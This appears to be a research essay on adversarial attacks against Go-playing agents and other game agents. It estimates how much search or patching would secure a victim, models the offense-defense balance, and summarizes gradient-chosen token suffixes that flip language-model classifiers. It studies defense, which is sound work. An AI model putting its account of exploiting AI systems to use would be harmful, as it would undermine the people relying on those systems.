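The attack results also provide little information about how much training the attacks required, because Li and colleagues trained each exploiter until it stopped improving and don't report how many steps that took. The win rates are so close to 100% that they can show little difference between the defenses. One defense might have taken ten times as many training steps to exploit as another, and the exploiters' final win rates would still be the same.

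Li and colleagues found that people could exploit the agents too, beating them fairly consistently with defensive play and well-timed low kicks. But unlike KataGo, these agents weren't superhuman, and the game's built-in opponent beat most of them. They also lacked the search that may have helped protect Rubin's card-game agents.

### Giving every defense the same training

Czempin and Gleave's defenders and those in *Street Fighter* all received different amounts of training. But Rudolph and colleagues gave seven methods 10 million steps each, in five games small enough to calculate exploitability exactly: a version of Liar's Dice and four versions of tic-tac-toe and 3×3 Hex in which players can't see each other's moves.

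Each method was tested with 50 combinations of settings in each game, and the best five were then retrained from ten new random starts. This took 7,000 training runs and more than 345,000 hours of processor time. Every method used the same network size.

None of PSRO, fictitious self-play, ESCHER and R-NaD outperformed ordinary *policy-gradient* methods such as PPO, which make moves more likely when they lead to better results. The policy-gradient methods ran in self-play with a stronger push toward random play than usual, which also acts as regularization. PSRO did badly in three of the games. In one version of Hex, it reached an exact equilibrium in some runs but not in others with the same settings.

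Ten million steps may be too few for methods that build up a collection of opponents. In preliminary tests, every method was still becoming less exploitable at that point. Rudolph and colleagues also tested only the original version of PSRO, although dozens of variants exist, and they don't claim to have settled the question. The methods also use different amounts of compute per step, so giving each the same number of steps doesn't quite equalize compute.

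Yu and colleagues allowed much longer training. Their method, NashPG, keeps R-NaD's changing reference policy but adds the penalty directly to an ordinary policy-gradient method. They prove that an idealized version gets closer to an equilibrium with every round. The proof doesn't cover the practical algorithm, which uses neural networks and stops each round early.

In all but the smallest of the seven games, each method got 250,000 training updates, which PSRO and fictitious self-play divided among 25 successive policies. In the games where exploitability could be calculated exactly, NashPG was about as hard to exploit as the other methods, or harder. PSRO and fictitious self-play often improved more slowly, and in some games they never caught up.

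Three games were too large for exact calculation: full-size Liar's Dice, Battleship and a two-player version of no-limit Texas Hold'em. In these games, Yu and colleagues trained a new exploiter against each agent for 10,000 updates, or 4% of the agent's own training. In direct matches, NashPG beat PSRO by an average of 0.153 points per game at Liar's Dice and 0.092 at Battleship, equivalent to winning about 58% and 55% of games (calculated). The methods ranked in broadly the same order against the exploiters as in the matches. KataGo's losses to a beginner-level program are a reason not to rely on matches alone.

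Another test suggests that the learning algorithm itself matters a great deal. Yu and colleagues kept R-NaD's changing reference policy but replaced its update rule with PPO. In the larger games, this closed most of the gap to NashPG without any new opponents.

Both of these studies hold the defender's training roughly equal, but they measure how much an attacker wins, not how much training it needs. Rudolph and colleagues calculate the perfect attack in roughly 30 to 90 seconds, whichever method trained the victim. Yu and colleagues fix the exploiter's budget in the large games, and a different budget could change the ranking. This happened in Laser Tag, where adversaries took longer to outperform victims trained against populations but, with further training of up to 50 million steps, did better against them than against victims trained by self-play.

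## What would the trends imply if they continued?

None of the training methods tried on Go has produced a program that resists newly trained adversaries, but a defender can always use more compute. We can use the measured win rates to estimate roughly how much more search a victim would need to be secure, and a simple model to work out what further patching would have to achieve. Both calculations extrapolate far beyond the data, so they indicate how far away a secure program might be and aren't forecasts.

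### How much search would be enough?

Take a defender who wants to cut an adversary's win rate to 1%. Let $E(p)$ be the Elo lead that a win rate of $p$ implies, so that $E(0.01)=-798$. Suppose the adversary wins a share $p$ of games at the most search anyone has tested, and keeps losing $s$ Elo each time the victim's visits double. The victim then needs

$$\frac{E(p)-E(0.01)}{s}\ \text{further doublings}.$$

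The adversary a9 won 42% of games against v9, the victim with nine rounds of adversarial training, at 65,536 visits. That is a deficit of 56 Elo, and the measured slope is 29.8 Elo per doubling, so the calculation is

$$\frac{-56+798}{29.8}\approx 24.9,\qquad 65{,}536\times 2^{24.9}\approx 2\ \text{trillion visits per move}.$$

At ten million visits an hour, the most that high-end consumer hardware manages, one move would take more than 23 years.

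The table repeats the arithmetic for all five cyclic attacks that decline slowly with search. The last three columns are extrapolations, and the times assume that every network runs at the same speed.

| Victim | Win rate at the most search tested | Further doublings | Visits per move | Time per move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 network | 72% at 10 million | 23.6 | 130 trillion | 1,500 years |
| May 2023 network | 17.5% at 100,000 | 9.8 | 90 million | 9 hours |
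| December 2023 network | 27% at 65,536 | 8.9 | 32 million | 3 hours |
| May 2024 network | 56% at 65,536 | 22.6 | 400 billion | 5 years |
| v9 | 42% at 65,536 | 24.9 | 2 trillion | 23 years |

Small errors in the slope change the estimate enormously over so many doublings. If each of v9's win rates came from 200 games, its slope could be anywhere from about 12 to 48 Elo per doubling. With the 42% held fixed, the estimate then ranges from 3 billion visits to more than $10^{23}$. Even 3 billion visits would take about 13 days per move, so the conclusion that search alone is impractical for v9 is much better supported than the figure of 2 trillion.

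### Why the line could bend

These projections assume that the adversary's log-odds fall in a straight line as the logarithm of the victim's search rises. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024) shows that, for attacks on language models, a line of this kind implies that the success rate follows a power law in compute when successes are rare. By the same algebra, a9's win rate against v9 would eventually fall in proportion to $n^{-0.25}$, where $n$ is the victim's visits, so each halving of the win rate would take about 16 times as much search. But no theory requires win rates in Go to follow this rule, and each line in the table is drawn through just two points.

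The win rate of a9 could fall faster than the trend implies. If most of its traps are about equally deep, its wins should disappear quickly once the defender's search routinely reads them to the end. The atari-adversary's win rate dropped this way, from 81% to 4% in three doublings. For a9, the drop could begin at any number of visits above 65,536.

The decline in the adversary's win rate could also flatten. Its wins probably include both shallow and deep traps, and extra search removes the shallow ones first. If a fifth of all games contained a trap too deep for any feasible search, the win rate would level off near 20%. The 2022 network's results may show some flattening, since the adversary lost only 30 Elo per doubling over the last tenfold increase in visits. Extending that slope instead of the average raises the number of visits required from 130 trillion to about 50 quadrillion, although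 chance could explain the difference in slopes.

The line also describes only one frozen adversary, and a new one would shift it. The December 2023 network appears to need the fewest visits for protection, at 32 million. But the big-adversary, which trained against a later network, won 35% of games against the December 2023 network at the same 65,536 visits. If the big-adversary also lost 70 Elo per doubling of visits, protection would require 61 million visits, nearly twice as many.

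Attackers couldn't train directly against a victim that uses trillions of visits, because they would have to run all that search themselves. They would need an exploit that keeps working against far more search than they trained against, as a9's did between 512 and 65,536 visits.

### Why cheap patches don't settle the matter

The training results seem to favor defenders, since finding attacks took 18 times as much compute as defending against them over nine rounds. Tseng and colleagues nevertheless conclude that their results suggest a balance favoring attackers.

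*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) lists several meanings of "balance", including the difficulty or efficiency of attacking, the damage attacks do and the incentive to attack. The 18-to-1 ratio compares the compute used to discover an exploit with the compute used to patch it once it is known. Tseng and colleagues' conclusion is about whether a victim whose training is finished withstands an attack it was not trained against.

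Both can be true because the defender moves first. The defender finishes training the victim and releases it, and the victim then stays frozen. The attacker studies it and can try one approach after another, needing only one to work, whereas the defender had to deal with all of them in advance.

If the researchers had added a tenth round of defense, the new victim would probably have beaten a9, as each earlier victim beat the adversary it trained against. That result would have shown only that the defender had moved last, and the victim's security would still have depended on what weaknesses an eleventh or twelfth attack could find.

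A defender who doesn't wait for outsiders to report exploits also has to spend compute finding them. In the nine rounds, finding and patching an exploit took about 600 GPU-days on average, of which patching took only 31. The defender has to find and patch every exploit before the program is secure, while an attacker only has to find one. The defender's total compute therefore depends as much on the number of exploits left as on the compute needed for each.

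### A finite stock of exploits

A small model makes this concrete. Suppose the victim starts with $N$ exploits, and finding the first costs $a$. Each patch removes one exploit and multiplies the cost of finding the next by $g$. A patch itself costs $c$. A defender who finds and patches $m$ exploits then spends

$$D(m)=a\,(1+g+\dots+g^{m-1})+cm=a\,\frac{g^m-1}{g-1}+cm \quad (g\neq 1).$$

An attacker who arrives after that has to spend $a\,g^m$ if any exploits remain. If $m=N$, no amount is enough.

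Let $a=500$ and $c=30$ GPU-days, close to the averages in the nine rounds, and let the compute needed for discovery grow by 10% each time ($g=1.1$). Suppose the defender has 20,000 GPU-days, a little less than it took to train KataGo's 2022 network.

**The defender wins if the stock is 10 exploits.** Finding and patching all ten takes $500\times\frac{1.1^{10}-1}{0.1}+300\approx 8{,}270$ GPU-days, which is well within the budget, and leaves no attack available however much compute the attacker uses.

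The defender loses when the stock is 1,000 exploits. The defender's budget covers only 16 of them, which take 18,455 GPU-days. An attacker can find the seventeenth with $500\times 1.1^{16}\approx 2{,}300$ GPU-days, about an eighth of what the defender used.

In the second case, the defender would lose even if patches took no compute, because finding a seventeenth exploit would still exceed the budget.

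With a large stock, the result depends on $g$:

| Growth factor $g$ | Exploits patched within the budget | Defender's spending | Attacker's cost for the next exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 37 | 19,610 | 500 |
| 1.1 | 16 | 18,455 | 2,297 |
| 1.5 | 7 | 16,296 | 8,543 |
| 2.0 | 5 | 15,650 | 16,000 |
| 2.5 | 4 | 12,808 | 19,531 |

If the compute needed for a discovery grows by a factor of $g$ each round, then after many rounds the compute the attacker needs approaches $g-1$ times the total the defender has used. At 10% growth per round, the attacker needs about a tenth of the defender's total. The attacker needs more compute than the defender only if the compute needed for a discovery more than doubles each round.

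### What the Go runs say about the model

The Go data aren't enough to determine $g$. Fitting a constant growth rate to the compute used in the nine attacks gives a rise of 8% per round, but the 95% interval runs from a fall of about 10% to a rise of about 30% (calculated). The interval also assumes that the nine attacks were equally successful, which they weren't, so the compute figures may understate the growth.

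Attack compute looks unlikely to double every round. At that rate, the run for the ninth attack, a9, would have taken 256 times as much compute as the first, or about 61,000 GPU-days instead of 1,005. However, a9 built on eight earlier attacks, so an outside attacker might need more compute. Training also improves in sudden jumps, so a real defender could use the average compute per discovery and find nothing.

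Some evidence supports the idea of a stock of existing weaknesses. Tseng and colleagues observe that an adversary able to beat one victim in the series could also beat the earlier ones. The weakness that a9 exploits therefore probably existed before the later patches, rather than being caused by them.

The number of such weaknesses is unknown and depends on how well the victim generalizes. The victims had to learn variations more or less separately that a person would treat as one attack. A training method that taught the general idea would remove many exploits with one patch, which would help the defender far more than reducing the compute needed for each patch.

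### When both sides spend more

In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) study what happens when attacker and defender both invest more, with the ratio of their investments held fixed. They model a conflict as a function $F(A,D)$, the success an attacker can expect after investing $A$ against a defender who has invested $D$. In simple models of ground invasions and cyberattacks, scaling up both investments favors the attacker at first and the defender later.

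Their cyberattack model counts *zero-days*, which are software flaws that the attacker has found and the defender hasn't. A system has $N$ flaws, one unit of effort finds one flaw, and the two sides search independently. The attacker finds $A$ flaws, and the defender has already found each of those with probability $D/N$. As long as neither side exceeds $N$, the expected number of zero-days is

$$A\left(1-\frac{D}{N}\right).$$

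If there are ten flaws and both sides put in equal effort, the attacker has on average 0.9 zero-days when each side has found one flaw, 2.5 when each has found five, 0.9 when each has found nine, and none when each has found all ten. The number rises at first because the two sides mostly find different flaws, then falls because the defender has found most of them.

A Go attacker needs only one working exploit, which delays the shift in advantage to the defender. In the same example, the chance that the attacker holds at least one unpatched flaw is 90% when each side has found one of the ten flaws, 99.6% when each has found five, and still 90% when each has found nine. It falls to zero only when the defender has found all ten (calculated).

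Garfinkel and Dafoe give four conditions that together guarantee this pattern, and the Go results can be set against each:

- *Local defense superiority* means that an attack fails once the defender fully covers it. This roughly holds in Go, where each victim in the nine rounds learned to beat the adversary it trained against in nearly all games.
- *Gap exploitation* means that at lower levels of investment the attacker can find something the defender hasn't covered. Every new attack on a patched network is an example.
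- *Aggregative success* means that the whole attack fails if all its parts fail, and achieves something if any part succeeds. This holds too, since one reliable exploit is enough to win most games.
- *Defensive saturation* means that a large enough investment covers everything. Nobody has reached this point in Go.

The defensive phase depends on saturation, which doesn't occur in every conflict. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that a ship defending itself with missiles could reach saturation, because interceptors packed densely enough would interfere with one another. They expect growing investment in that kind of conflict to keep favoring the attacker. Go could resemble either the software case or the missile case.

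The Go results don't clearly show the offensive phase either. For the five slow attacks, the defender's total training compute was about 4 to 11 times the adversary's (calculated), and this ratio didn't consistently rise or fall as the totals grew. The adversaries' win rates also differ too much for a fair comparison.

Even if saturation is possible, defenders have to invest enough to reach it. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) makes this point about companies, arguing that Garfinkel and Dafoe's result matters in practice only if companies actually invest in defense. KataGo's developers gave cyclic positions only a tiny share of self-play. The nine-round experiment was more ambitious, but its attacks and defenses together used only about a quarter as much compute as training the 2022 network. Neither effort was large enough to rule out a later phase that favors the defender.

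Two features of Go make that phase harder to reach than the zero-day model implies. First, the atari-adversary, the stall-adversary and a9 learned three different attacks, although they used the same basic algorithm against the same victim. Garfinkel and Dafoe note that automated tools might instead lead both sides to the same flaws, which would help the defender. Second, the attacker has the advantage of acting last, which their model leaves out because all investment happens in a single round. They suspect that adding rounds wouldn't usually change the pattern, but they hadn't explored this in depth.

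### Language models

Howe and colleagues measured the trade-off between attack and defense compute directly, mostly with language models trained to classify text, for example as spam or not spam. The adversarially trained models ranged from 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters. The main attack used the model's gradients to choose ten tokens (words or pieces of words) to add to the end of a text so that the model would change its answer. For every model size studied, doubling the compute for adversarial training less than doubled the compute an attacker needed for a 2% success rate. If the attacker's compute grew as the square root of the defender's, for instance, a defender who used a hundred times as much compute would force the attacker to use only ten times as much. But larger models started from a better position, and Howe and colleagues think that defense could eventually require less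 compute than attack if that trend continued. Without adversarial training, larger models were not reliably harder to attack. On the spam task, one fiftyfold increase in parameters made the attack more successful.

As in Go, the defenses generalized only partly. Larger models that had trained against added text at the end also resisted it fairly well when it came nine-tenths of the way through, but no model reliably resisted it at the beginning. The numbers don't apply to Go. Howe and colleagues' attack optimizes the added tokens separately for each text, so the attacker has to spend compute on every input, whereas a Go adversary can reuse its training in every game against the same victim. Their attacker also sees gradients, which the Go attackers don't. Its success rose smoothly with compute, which makes extrapolation safer than it is for Go adversaries that improve in jumps. Classifying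 a text is also a single decision, so the results are weak evidence about an agent that has to survive hundreds of moves against an opponent.

### Ways to shift the balance

Tseng and colleagues think that training against a large enough collection of attacks might fully secure a Go program, and they propose generating attacks more efficiently. One option is *latent adversarial training*, which trains the network to withstand small changes to its internal activations that cause it to make a mistake. The method searches for these changes instead of a complete sequence of moves that defeats the network. Howe and colleagues report that such methods find training examples more efficiently than their own attack, and they suggest that this could help defenders relative to attackers.

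In the stock model, the effect of the more efficient method depends on who has it. Suppose it cuts the defender's discovery compute tenfold, to $a=50$, with $g=1.1$ and a stock of 1,000. The defender can then remove 38 exploits with the same 20,000 GPU-days, instead of 16. An attacker with the old method would need about 18,700 GPU-days to find the next exploit, eight times the original 2,300. But if the attacker also has the new method, the next exploit would take only 1,870, less than it did originally. With a stock of 30, the defender could remove every exploit using about 9,100 GPU-days, and the attacker's access to the method would no longer matter.

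This is Garfinkel and Dafoe's pattern again, with more efficient discovery in place of larger budgets. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) raises the same concern about tools that detect software vulnerabilities, since the tools may also help malicious users find and exploit those vulnerabilities. Latent methods favor the defender in one way, because an attacker needs access to the network's internals to use them and can't rely on queries alone, although anybody can download KataGo's weights.

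Another proposal is to replace self-play with methods such as PSRO or DeepNash's regularized learning, which might find and remove exploits during ordinary training. However, neither outperformed simpler methods in Rudolph and colleagues' tests on small games.

Tseng and colleagues also suggest updating the victim while it is in use, so that the attacker would no longer be the last to adapt. If an attacker had to play all its training games against a victim on the defender's servers, the defender could notice the repeated losses and start learning to counter the exploit before the adversary finished training. Most of the nine defense runs took fewer than 40 GPU-days, so the defender could make many such updates. The approach would not help against an attacker who could train privately on a copy of the victim.

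Neither Go study tested a victim that responds to its attacker. The closest case is the continuous-adversary, which kept improving during training although its victim kept changing, so a changing victim isn't enough by itself to stop an attacker from improving. But KataGo's developers didn't know about that attack while it was being trained, and they largely stopped it within months of learning about it.
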